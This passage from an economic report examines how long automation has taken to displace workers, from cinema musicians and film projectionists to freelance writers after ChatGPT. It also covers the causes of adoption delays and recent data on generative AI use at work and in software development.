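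The Bureau also looked for 101 of the musicians who had lost theater jobs in Washington. Within about a year, 11 had full-time work playing elsewhere, 19 had part-time work in music and 21 had changed occupations. Another 22 had no work, 20 had left the city, and the Bureau could not trace the other eight. Radio stations were hiring, but one local station paid its 81 musicians an average of $63 for four weeks, less than a theater had paid for one week.

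Measured from 1926, the automation lag for cinema musicians was four to five years.

### Film projectionists

Sound film was good for projectionists at first. In most unionized theaters, two licensed operators replaced one operator and a boy helper. The big theater chains told the Bureau that they had hired more new operators than the roughly 10,000 musicians who had lost their jobs. That is unlikely, because the projectionists' union grew by only about 7,700 members between 1926 and 1931, and nearly all the "new" operators in Washington were former helpers. The city's unionized theaters had 69 licensed operators and 34 helpers before sound, and 107 licensed operators afterwards. The helpers' pay rose from about $15 a week to at least $40.

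The number of projectionists began to shrink decades later, when theaters bought *platters*, large turntables that held an entire film and let one projectionist look after many screens. Digital projection then eliminated most of the remaining work, because films that arrive as computer files have no reels to splice and thread, and a manager can schedule every screen from one computer.

The big studios agreed on a technical standard for digital projection in 2005. About a fifth of American screens were digital by the end of 2009, and nearly all were by 2014. The main obstacle at first was that theaters would have to buy the projectors while studios would get most of the savings, because a digital copy cost far less than a film print. Studios resolved this by paying a *virtual print fee* toward the projector each time they released a film to a digital screen.

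Suppose, roughly in line with prices at the time, that a film print costs $1,500 and a digital copy $150. A studio that pays the theater an $800 fee per film still saves $550. A screen that shows 20 new films a year earns $16,000 in fees, which pays off a $70,000 projector in about six years at a discount rate of 8%. Eliminating the projectionist's job saves much less, only about $3,100 a year per screen if one projectionist earning $25,000 looks after eight screens.

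Theaters also eventually had little choice. Around the start of 2014, Paramount became the first major studio to stop releasing new films on film stock in the United States. As with sound, a few suppliers could make the old method useless everywhere at once. No rule required a projectionist's signature either. Many cities had licensed projectionists because early film caught fire easily, but manufacturers had switched to safer film by the early 1950s.

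Half of American cinema screens had converted to digital projection by about 2011, some six years after the standard for it was published. Projectionists probably lost their jobs soon after each conversion, although film platters had already eliminated many of those jobs.

### Freelance writers and translators

On websites such as Upwork and Fiverr, clients hire freelancers for one project at a time. Brookings points out that such markets should react to AI sooner than ordinary employment, where contracts are rigid and each job combines many tasks. A client who tries ChatGPT instead of a freelancer doesn't have to dismiss anyone or reorganize an office.

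Postings for content writing on Upwork fell more than twice as fast as postings overall between early 2023 and early 2025, according to *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a report by staff of OpenAI and Upwork. Content writing's share of postings then fell by nearly a third in a year, from 1.84% to 1.27%.

Chin and colleagues also compared 63 kinds of work on Upwork with what people do in ChatGPT. If people were using ChatGPT instead of hiring freelancers, work that is relatively common in ChatGPT should lose share on Upwork and other work should gain. Of the 63 kinds, 43 followed this pattern and 20 did the opposite, so substitution is only part of the explanation.

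In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) used payment records from Ramp, an expense management company. Of the firms that were paying freelance marketplaces in the spring of 2022, more than half paid them nothing three years later. The firms that had relied most on freelancers spent only 3 cents more on OpenAI and Anthropic for each dollar they cut from freelancers.

The 3 cents is not a reliable measure of the cost of replacing a dollar of freelance work. Stevens included only firms that had paid freelancers in each of the first two quarters of 2022. Freelance projects end, so many of these firms would have stopped paying anyway. The heaviest users had the most to cut, and their spending was already falling before ChatGPT came out. The estimate for the next most reliant group was 30 cents.

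Difference-in-differences studies, like the one of telephone operators, are more reliable. Those of ChatGPT use work it could not do as the comparison group after its release in November 2022. Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (*Winners and losers of generative AI*, 2025) sorted more than 3 million postings into 116 groups of skills. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (*Who Is AI Replacing?*, 2025) used 1.4 million postings, according to The Decoder. Qiao, Rui and Xiong (*AI and Jobs*, 2023) matched translators with construction designers who had similar experience, pay and ratings. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that a fourth study, by Hui, Reshef and Zhou, found much smaller effects.

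| Study | Outcome | Comparison group | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teutloff and colleagues | Postings for work ChatGPT can do | Unaffected skills | −25% |
| Demirci and colleagues | Postings for writing and coding | Manual-intensive work | −21% |
| Qiao and colleagues | Jobs accepted by translators | Construction designers | −9% |
| Hui and colleagues | Jobs of exposed freelancers | Less exposed freelancers | −2% |

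The first three estimates cover less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so some displacement was very fast. The size of the displacement depends on how narrowly the work is defined. Teutloff and colleagues found that postings fell 59% for writing the "About Us" pages of websites, compared with 23% for translation between Western European languages. Postings fell most for projects lasting up to three weeks.

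The 25% estimate may be too high. Postings for substitutable work fell by only 7% in absolute terms, which implies that postings for unaffected skills, the comparison group, grew by about 24% (0.93 / 0.75 = 1.24). If clients saved money on writing and spent some of it on other freelancers, ChatGPT increased demand in the comparison group, and the difference between the two groups overstates the loss.

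Freelancers could also move to other work, which may be one reason estimates that track individual freelancers are smaller than those that track job postings. Knowledge at Wharton describes research that found total contracts and earnings on a platform held steady after ChatGPT's release, while copywriters and translators were especially likely to switch fields.

Qiao and colleagues also report that translators' earnings fell by 30%, but this estimate is sensitive to how they adjusted zero values. Translators in the full data took no new jobs in about four fifths of months, and the estimate uses the logarithm of earnings, which is undefined at zero.

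### When AI stops helping freelancers

Web developers accepted 6% more jobs after ChatGPT's release, according to Qiao and colleagues, who suggest that AI helps workers up to a certain point and then hurts them. In the standard model of competition they start from, each seller's profit is proportional to

(a − c)²

where *a* is the most any client would pay and *c* is the seller's cost of doing the job. AI lowers both. Suppose *a* is 100 and *c* is 40. If a new model cuts *c* to 20 and *a* to 95, the gap widens from 60 to 75 and profit rises by 56%. If the next one cuts *c* to 10 and *a* to 60, the gap is only 50 and profit is 31% below where it started. A freelancer's costs can't fall below zero, but clients' willingness to pay can keep falling as AI does more of the job alone.

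In line with this idea, Qiao and colleagues found no market in which ChatGPT's first release hurt freelancers and GPT-4 then helped them. But they compared only two releases, and Demirci and colleagues found that coding postings fell over roughly the same period. Web development's share of Upwork postings fell by 2 percentage points between early 2025 and early 2026, the largest drop of any category in Chin and colleagues' data. Mobile development gained 2.3 points, so demand for programmers may have moved rather than disappeared.

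Freelance writers had almost none of the protections that slowed automation in other occupations. They deliver a finished text, need no license, and have no contract once a project ends. Their bargaining position may also be getting worse. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) found that in the Upwork categories most exposed to AI, a freelancer's background has become a weaker predictor of whom clients hire, and price a stronger one.

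The lag for routine writing was under a year, counting from ChatGPT's release. It was longer for translation, because machine translation was already good enough for some everyday work by the late 2010s. Displacement is still partial in both cases.

### What the fast cases do to the average

Adding fast cases to a list of slow ones can greatly change the average. The table uses the time until about half the jobs or equipment had changed. It leaves out freelancers because only a few narrow kinds of freelance work have lost half their postings.

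| Case | Starting date | Years to the halfway point |
|---|---|---|
| Bell telephones | 1917 | about 18 |
| Office elevators | 1950 | about 17 |
| Unstaffed metros | 1981 | more than 42 |
| Cinema musicians | 1926 | 4 to 5 |
| Digital projection | 2005 | 5 to 6 |

The first three cases average at least 26 years, and all five average at least 17. Replacing metros with the Manhattan docks, which lost most of their work within ten years of the first regular transatlantic container service, lowers the average to about 11. All these lists are defensible, so none of the averages is a good estimate for a typical occupation. "Usually decades" describes the famous cases, and a list picked for speed would mislead just as much in the other direction. Mansfield's twelve industrial innovations, which averaged 7.8 years, are a fairer sample, though he measured adoption rather than jobs.

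Fast cases are also easy to miss because they often involve only part of an occupation. Most cinema musicians lost their jobs, but "musician" survived as a census category, so the episode would not appear in a count of vanished occupations like Bessen's. Job losses among people who write "About Us" pages would not appear in one either. Estimates that automating a whole occupation takes decades can therefore be far too long for people who do one kind of work within it.

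## What governs the length of the delay

Cinema musicians lost half their jobs within five years of a workable sound system, while most metro trains still have drivers more than forty years after the first unstaffed line opened. Economists and historians usually explain long delays in one of four ways. Reorganizing work around the machine takes years, the machine doesn't pay yet, someone has the power to block it, or it was never as good as people thought. These are the cases so far:

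| Work and machine | Technically feasible | First large adoption | Displacement | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators, dial exchanges | About 1917 in large cities | 1920s | At once in each town, nationally after 1930 | Interdependent tasks, small exchanges, growing demand |
| Elevator operators, offices | About 1950 | 1950s | Half gone by about 1967 | Old elevators, nervous tenants |
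| Bank tellers, cash machines | Mid-1970s | Early 1980s | Fewer per branch, but no lasting fall in the total before 2007 | New branches |
| Bank tellers, phone banking | Late 2000s | 2010s | Down 44% from 2007 to 2023, from all causes | Customers' habits |
| Dockworkers, containers | About 1966 | Late 1960s | Down 91% in Manhattan by 1975–76 | New ships and ports |
| Dockworkers, automated terminals | Disputed | 9% of terminals by 2025 | Small | Expensive equipment, uncertain gains, some union contracts |
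| Metro drivers | 1981 on new lines | 11% of the network by 2023 | Small | Old stations and trains, small savings per passenger |
| Taxi drivers | 2020 in mapped areas | 2025–26 | Small so far | Losses, city-by-city expansion |
| Truck drivers | About 2026 on a few routes | None yet | None yet | Technology only just ready |
| Radiologists | Early 2020s for some screening | None without a doctor's check | None | Narrow software, payment rules, growing demand |
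| Cinema musicians | 1926 | 1929 | Half gone by 1930–31 | Very little delay |
| Film projectionists | 2005 | About 2010 | Soon after each conversion | Theaters paid while studios saved |
| Freelance writers | Late 2022 | 2023 | Partial, within a year | Very little delay |

Several of these dates could be off by a few years. Thirteen cases are too few for statistics but enough for comparisons, and an explanation that works for telephones but not for metros is at best incomplete.

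### Reorganizing work around the machine

The economic historian Paul David made the electric motor the standard example of a technology that had to wait for complementary investment. Before electricity, a factory usually had one large steam engine or water wheel. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains that this engine or wheel turned long iron shafts under the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were working, and one breakdown could stop a whole room.

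Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883. Most early users put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Later factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft (*group drive*), and eventually gave each machine its own motor (*unit drive*). Electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and about 78% in 1929.

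Saving energy was a weak reason to switch to electric drive. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel was only 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so the saving was at most 0.75% of that cost. The larger gain came from rearranging the factory. With unit drive, machines could stand in the order of the work, and overhead cranes could run where the belts had been. Roofs no longer had to hold up heavy shafts, so buildings could be lighter. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarized reports from manufacturers that electric driving often raised output by 20 to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

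These manufacturers had chosen to electrify, so their reports may be too favorable. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) compares factories in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926 and finds that those that electrified increased their productivity and output relative to those that did not. The study links delays in electrification to power transmission and finance, which factory owners could do little about.

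If reorganization causes the delay, new workplaces should adopt the machine well before old ones that pay the same wages. Factories fit this prediction. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a Connecticut plant with six wings, which would have been very awkward to power from one central shaft. Metros fit it poorly, because most new track still opened with staff on the trains. Sound film and AI writing tools also fit the reorganization explanation well, since their users had to change little else and adopted them quickly.

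### The productivity J-curve

Reorganization can also delay when a machine's benefits appear in official statistics. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2020), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, point out that a technology such as AI requires companies to invest in new processes and skills, and that national accounts measure this investment poorly.

Suppose a firm with 100 workers makes 100 units a year, then moves 10 of the workers to redesigning its production. Recorded output per worker falls by 10%, even though the redesign is valuable. If the firm later makes 115 units with all 100 workers, recorded productivity rises by 28% from its low point, nearly twice the true gain of 15%. On a graph, this dip and rise look roughly like a J. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official measure, mostly because of uncounted investment related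 to software.

The J-curve explains why productivity gains appear late in the statistics, not why adoption or job losses come late. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021 and found that manufacturers' productivity did fall at first when they adopted industrial AI. The factories accumulated unfinished goods and cut staff during this period, so some displacement came before the productivity gains.

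Older businesses had the largest losses. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, about a third of their losses came from abandoning structured ways of managing production. Early adopters later grew faster than other factories, but this result covers only the ones that survived.

### Ordinary profit and loss

Slow adoption may need no special explanation if the old method was still cheaper. Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, tested this idea on American farms between 1910 and 1960. In their model, farmers can rent tractors, horses and land by the year and switch between them at no cost. With actual prices, wages and interest rates as inputs, the model closely reproduced the slow, S-shaped spread of the tractor.

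Part of the reason is that tractors kept improving. Their quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, while the average price after inflation rose only modestly. The other part is wages, which fell by half in the early 1930s and doubled in the 1940s. Horses needed more labor than tractors for the same work, so higher wages made horses relatively more expensive.

Manuelli and Seshadri estimate an elasticity of substitution of about 5.5 between tractors and horses. This means that a 10% fall in the relative cost of tractor power would raise its use relative to horse power by about 78%. With substitution this easy, modest changes in wages and quality can have large effects. They reran the model with one factor changed at a time:

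| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| Wages stay at their 1910 level | About 30% too few tractors by the late 1950s |
| Tractor quality stays at its 1910 level | Far too few tractors, especially after 1940 |
| A 1910 tractor is as good as a 1960 one | Actual adoption looks too slow |
| Horse prices stay at their 1910 level | Almost no change |

The close fit is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of the model's parameters to match the data for 1910 and 1960 and adjusted farm productivity every year to match actual output. The model also fits the number of horses poorly after 1940.

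Studies that compared costs on farms of different sizes reached a different conclusion. Manuelli and Seshadri cite Sally Clarke's estimate that in 1929, for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor, another should have bought one but hadn't. Clarke attributed this to farmers' trouble borrowing. The model explains the national total without such obstacles, but some farmers could still have faced them.

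### When to scrap old equipment

The economist W. E. G. Salter gave the standard rule for replacing equipment in *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960). A company should keep an old machine until its running cost is higher than the full cost of a new one, including the purchase price. The price the company paid for the old machine is a sunk cost and shouldn't affect the decision.

Suppose an old machine costs $10 to run for each unit it makes. A new one costs $6 per unit to run and $5 per unit to buy, for a total of $11. A company with working old machines should keep them, but a company building a new factory should buy the new kind unless it can get the old kind for less than $1 per unit. The two methods can therefore exist side by side for years.

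If the running cost is all wages, a 25% raise brings both totals to $12.50. After a 50% raise, the old machine costs $15 and the new one $14, so even the company with old machines should replace them.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute American factories' slow adoption of electricity before the 1920s largely to old plants that still worked too well to replace. Real industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher than ten years earlier, partly because mass immigration from Europe had ended. Electricity had also become cheaper. Manufacturing productivity, measured as output relative to labor and capital together, grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1%.

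Because cheap power, high wages and better factory layouts arrived together, researchers can't separate their effects using national figures. A better test would compare factories that paid the same price for power but different wages.

Salter's rule also fits the Paris metro and the slow conversion of old office elevators, but not the owners who kept operators in new automatic elevators in the 1950s.

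### Waiting for a better machine

Expected price cuts make waiting attractive because they raise the cost of owning a machine now. For one year, apart from running costs, that cost is

p₀ − (1 − δ)p₁ / (1 + r)

where p₀ is the price of a new machine today, p₁ is the price of a new one next year, δ is the share of its usefulness that the machine loses in a year, and r is the interest rate. Take a $100,000 machine that loses 10% of its usefulness a year, with interest at 8%. If prices stay the same, a year's ownership costs about $16,700. If new machines will be 20% cheaper next year, it costs about $33,300, twice as much. Renting doesn't avoid the problem, because the machine's owner has to charge enough to cover the loss in value.

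The expectation of lower prices may have discouraged farmers from buying tractors before the mid-1920s, while quality-adjusted prices were falling steeply. It can't explain why many still waited after that, when those prices had nearly stopped falling. If buyers are waiting for lower prices, sales should rise once prices level off, even if nothing else changes.

### Law and organized resistance

In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues that the spread of labor-saving machines depends on political power. Before the Industrial Revolution, rulers who feared unrest often sided with workers against new machines. But in the 1810s, the British government sent troops against the Luddites, textile workers who smashed machinery, and mechanization continued.

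The best example for this view is New York's subway conductors, whose contract protects their jobs although most metros run without conductors. The ban on fully automated terminals at East Coast ports and Medicare's payment rule for scans also fit it.

In most of the other cases, resistance made little difference to the timing. Theater musicians won some extra months of pay. Feigenbaum and Gross describe steady newspaper coverage of operators losing their jobs to dial telephones, followed by congressional hearings where union representatives opposed AT&T's executives. Hearings in 1940 raised the prospect of fully mechanized telephone service within a few years. AT&T took another 38 years to finish, and small exchanges were the slowest to convert because automation saved the least there.

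The best test of this explanation is to compare places that have access to the same machine but different laws. Texas allowed driverless trucks years before California did, but for most of that time hardly any ran in Texas without a person on board, so California's ban did little to protect drivers' jobs.

Such comparisons may underestimate the law's effect, because companies are unlikely to develop a machine they expect every government to ban. Resistance can also raise the price of automation without stopping it. Employers on the Pacific coast paid $29 million for the right to change dockworkers' rules, and an accountant would record that as an ordinary cost of the new methods.

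### Machines that were not good enough

Many famous delays are shorter if measured from when a machine could actually do the job. Examples include the delays for dial telephones, office elevators, sound film and robotaxis.

Tractors belong partly in this group, because farmers in 1920 could not buy the much better tractors of 1955. Gross found in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* that early tractors spread quickly in the few kinds of farm work they suited, but spread to other kinds only after manufacturers made them more versatile. A national count of tractors combines these two stages, which makes them look like one slow adoption.

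A machine's quality has to be judged on evidence independent of its adoption, such as AT&T's records of connection times and errors or the Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. Otherwise, any machine that didn't spread can be dismissed after the fact as not good enough. On independent evidence, dial exchanges and unstaffed trains were ready by the dates in the table, so the decades of delay after those dates need a different explanation.

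### Growing demand

All four explanations are mainly about adoption, and an occupation can keep growing after employers adopt the machine. If the machine handles a share *s* of the work and saves a fraction *d* of the labor there, while the total amount of work grows by *g*, employment changes by a factor of

(1 − sd)(1 + g)

In 1930, 32% of Bell telephones were on dial. If conversion cut the labor needed by 36%, as Feigenbaum and Gross's estimate for smaller cities implies, the labor needed for the whole network fell by about 12%. A 13% growth in telephone service would have offset this. Even with the 75% saving that AT&T's engineers expected in large cities, 32% growth would have offset the reduction.

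Labor per unit of work is a better guide than total employment to whether adoption is slow. By that measure, cash machines were replacing labor in bank branches long before the number of tellers fell. On most metro lines, each train still needs a driver, so adoption itself is slow.

### How the causes combine

Removing one obstacle may change little if others remain. Suppose a metro operator needs five years to get permission for driverless trains, ten years to rebuild its stations and twelve years to wear out its current trains. If all three happen at the same time, the delay is twelve years, and instant permission would not shorten it. Replacing the trains immediately would save only two years, because the stations would still take ten. If each step has to wait for the one before, the delay is 27 years, and instant permission would save five.

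London faces its obstacles all at once, so an agreement with the drivers' unions would still leave the narrow tunnels and the high cost of conversion. Paris dealt with more of the steps one after another, from rebuilding the stations to waiting for drivers to retire.

Obstacles that each rule out automation in only some workplaces can also combine to rule it out in most. Suppose a machine works well enough in 80% of workplaces, is profitable in 50% and is legal in 50%. If these conditions are independent, all three hold in 20% of workplaces (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5). Making the machine work everywhere raises this to only 25%, while legalizing it everywhere raises it to 40%. In practice the conditions tend to occur together, since a machine is more likely to be profitable where it works well.

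Some causes, such as strong unions and AT&T's regulators, hindered automation in one way and encouraged it in another.

### What the broad data measure

Larger samples give a better idea of typical adoption times, although they contain little about jobs. Manuelli and Seshadri cite a study of 21 innovations that took an average of 15 years to go from 10% to 90% of their final level of use. In another study, of 265 innovations, most took between 15 and 30 years. The times vary widely. Hybrid corn took 4 to 12 years, and steam locomotives took 54. On a symmetrical S-curve, a technology that takes 15 to 30 years to go from 10% to 90% takes 7.5 to 15 years to go from 10% to 50%.

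The 45-year average that Comin and Hobijn found, using data from 166 countries, measures the time from invention to arrival in a country. They infer the date of arrival from how a technology's use grew later. In their model, growth depends partly on

ln(t − T)

where *t* is the current year and *T* is the year of arrival. This term grows five times as fast ten years after arrival as it does fifty years after. A country where growth is slowing sharply must therefore have started recently.

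In a 2008 version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn apply this method to steam and motor merchant ships and get arrival dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. These are not dates of first use, since Japanese companies were already running steamships in the 1870s. The model fits Japan's data badly because the country lost almost its entire merchant fleet in the Second World War.

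Comin and Hobijn also had to discard nearly a third of their estimates because these implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before anyone invented it. In the 2008 version, the remaining lags average 47 years, but some very long ones pull up that figure, and the median is 35. Differences between technologies account for 54% of the variation and differences between countries for 18%, so the 45-year average is a poor guide to the lag for any particular machine.

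Newer technologies arrive with less delay. The lag is 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented, or 43 years over a century, so the trend can't continue indefinitely. The trend is also weaker in advanced economies, where Fink and colleagues estimate that a technology invented a century later has a lag about 50% shorter, compared with about 70% in developing economies.

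The causes of these differences between countries are hard to separate because, for example, countries with good schools also tend to have higher wages and better infrastructure. In a paper for the New York Fed, Comin and Hobijn found that the most important influences on the speed of adoption were education, type of government, openness to trade and earlier adoption of related technologies. These overlap with several of the explanations above.

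A technology can also arrive in a country without being used heavily there. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), estimate arrival and intensity of use separately for 25 technologies. Using the same approach, Fink and colleagues found that after a technology arrives, developing economies use it only about 53% as intensively as advanced economies do.

A country's first use of a technology is even weaker evidence about jobs. According to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release, whereas the telegraph and the automobile took around four decades to spread around the world. A technology can reach a country with only a few users there, and they need not displace any workers. American farmers could buy tractors from 1910, but hours worked on farms stayed about the same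 until 1930, then fell by 76% over the next forty years.

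## How fast AI is entering work

In the second quarter of 2026, 45.2% of employed Americans used generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or code) for their jobs, up from 35.1% a year earlier, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026). In the same quarter, just over 21% of American firms used AI of any kind, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that TechInformed summarizes.

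### Why fewer firms than workers use AI

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses Census Bureau data, finds that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025 and that these firms employed 32% of workers. The share of workers is higher because the firms using AI were larger than average. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but have 26.6% of the jobs, according to TechInformed. The 18% and 32% figures would both be right if 17% of these small firms and 37% of larger ones used AI.

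Some workers also use AI without their employer's involvement. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, such as accounting, teaching and software development. About 40% of those whose employers neither encouraged nor provided chatbots had used one on the job. A manager answering a survey for such a firm might reasonably say that it doesn't use AI.

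*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census data with the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which asks senior leaders at American firms. That survey's employment-weighted estimate for November 2025 was much higher, at 78%. TechInformed attributes the gap between 18% and 78% to the size of the firms that adopt early, but size can't explain all of it. If 18% of firms used AI, including every firm with at least 50 employees, the employment-weighted share would still be only 77%. The Census data show adoption of just 50 to 60% even among very large firms in information, finance and professional services. The two surveys probably differ in what counts as using AI, or in who answers.

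According to the Federal Reserve (2026), the Census Bureau asked until November 2025 whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services" and has since asked about "any of its business functions", so figures from before and after the change are not comparable. Under the old wording, the share of firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025.

Most of this use is still light. Of the firms that use AI, 57% do so in three or fewer business functions. A Gallup poll in February 2026 found that half of American employees used AI at work, but *AI at Work, Quantified* explains that this includes people who used it only a few times a year. According to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*, 28% used it at least a few times a week and 13% every day. None of these surveys separates assistive from autonomous use, so they can't show how often AI does a task without anybody checking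 the result.

### Compared with the personal computer and the internet

Counting anyone who uses a technology for work at all sets a low threshold, but government surveys counted computer users the same way. In 1984, three years after IBM introduced its personal computer, about 25% of American workers used a computer on the job. Three years after ChatGPT's release, 41% used generative AI for work. Computer use passed 45% in about 1993, twelve years after the IBM PC's release, while generative AI took three and a half years to reach that level.

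The comparison is, if anything, generous to the computer, because the 1984 figure includes people at terminals connected to mainframes, which offices had used since long before 1981. For use anywhere, not only at work, AI's lead over the internet is also large. About a fifth of Americans were online two years after the internet opened fully to commercial traffic in 1995. By August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, 45% of adults under 65 used generative AI, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*

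However, AI was cheaper to try than the early PC. An employer had to spend thousands of dollars on each PC, while ChatGPT has a free version and runs on computers that workers already have. In the break-even condition, the purchase price P is close to zero for a chatbot, but the cost of reorganization R is not. The number of users therefore shows how quickly people try AI, but it is weak evidence of how quickly firms rebuild their work around it.

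### More code, but fewer extra releases

Programming is the best occupation for studying what happens after workers adopt AI, because developers' tools record each stage of the work. When developers finish a change to a program, they submit it as a *pull request*, which colleagues review before merging it into the product.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

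AI probably caused only part of the increase. The main estimate, which compares each developer with colleagues in the same month, is a 46% gain from AI at the level of use in April 2026. Two other methods give an average effect of only 14 to 18%. Their statistical support is weak, and they may understate the gain if it grows with experience. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so most firms should expect a smaller gain.

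Adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Old software may be an installed base, like a factory built around a steam engine. But the newer code also used more modern programming languages, which could explain some of the difference.

The extra pull requests overloaded the reviewers. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by a colleague fell from 89% to 68%, so the number with no human review rose about ninefold (3.1 × 0.32 / 0.11). AI programs took over much of the checking and by the end were reviewing 84% of pull requests. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, but that measure misses security flaws and code that will be hard to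 maintain.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, to the finished product. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier, using data on more than 100,000 people on the code-sharing site GitHub. The increase shrinks at each stage:

| Stage of work | Output after adopting the tools, as a multiple of output before |
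|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

AI coding tools other than autonomous agents raised commits by 140%, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 30% rise in releases. The usual figure, a 180% rise in coding activity, slightly exaggerates the difference because part of it comes from autonomous agents, which can't release software themselves. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate those agents' effect on releases.

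Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by how poorly code substitutes for the human work that follows it, such as reviewing, testing and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, compared with the 5.5 that Manuelli and Seshadri found for tractors and horses. In a simplified version with one later stage and equal weights, finished output is

(½c⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

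where *c* is the amount of code and *h* the amount of human work on later stages, both equal to 1 before AI. If code rises to 2.4 and human work stays the same, output rises by only 23%. Even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26%. But if the later stages could also handle twice as much, output would more than double.

AT&T had the same difficulty with automatic switching. The bottleneck may be easier to remove in software, because AI can also review and test code, as it did at the company He and colleagues studied. Demirer and colleagues could not observe software that firms write for internal use, for which releases may matter less.

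Releases of new apps have increased in several large app marketplaces since mid-2025, but total use of apps in the first three months after release has not risen in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them.

### AI research at OpenAI

Adoption has been much faster inside OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from $14 in late March (Tunguz, 2026). Tunguz also reports that by mid-August the typical researcher was running four agents in parallel.

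Few companies could copy this soon. At $2,400 a day per researcher, 250 working days would cost $600,000, although OpenAI runs its own models and pays less than the list price. Its staff also know the technology unusually well and can change their methods without waiting for a supplier or a regulator. Even at OpenAI, success varied from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so 46% is not the share of all research that AI can do.

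### What falling prices have done

High costs used to be a strong reason to expect slow adoption. In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Maja Svanberg and colleagues estimated that, at the costs of the time, the visual tasks worth automating with computer vision accounted for only 23% of the wages that American firms paid for visual work, such as inspecting products.

Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a small bakery whose five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A perfect system would save at most $14,400 a year, less than it would cost to develop and run. They calculated that even if costs halved every year, it would take until 2026 for machines to cost less than workers for half of the visual tasks.

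Some AI prices have fallen much faster than that. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, the price of running a language model as capable as GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (word fragments). But much of the bakery's cost came from collecting images and training a special system, so a cheaper language model would not have helped. A general model that can already interpret photographs may remove much of that expense, though the bakery would still need cameras and someone to act on the warnings.

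The 2024 estimate is therefore out of date, but it is uncertain by how much. The newer figure of 11% from Li and colleagues comes from a different model, so it doesn't mean automation has become less profitable.

AI prices have fallen, but bills have not, because people use far more AI. At the company He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on the main coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. This is still modest next to a salary. For a developer who costs the company $15,000 a month, each pull request would cost about $708 at 21.2 a month. If AI raised output by 46%, that would fall to about $512, including the $856 for AI but not the extra time colleagues spend on reviews.

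### White-collar jobs and call centers

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than pre-pandemic growth would imply, according to a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US (described in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The researchers found that firms were hiring fewer people rather than laying off workers. They cautioned that high interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic may have contributed to the shortfall.

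White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. AI may have prolonged the decline, but it is very unlikely to have started it, because ChatGPT had been out for only five months by then and few firms could have reorganized around it.

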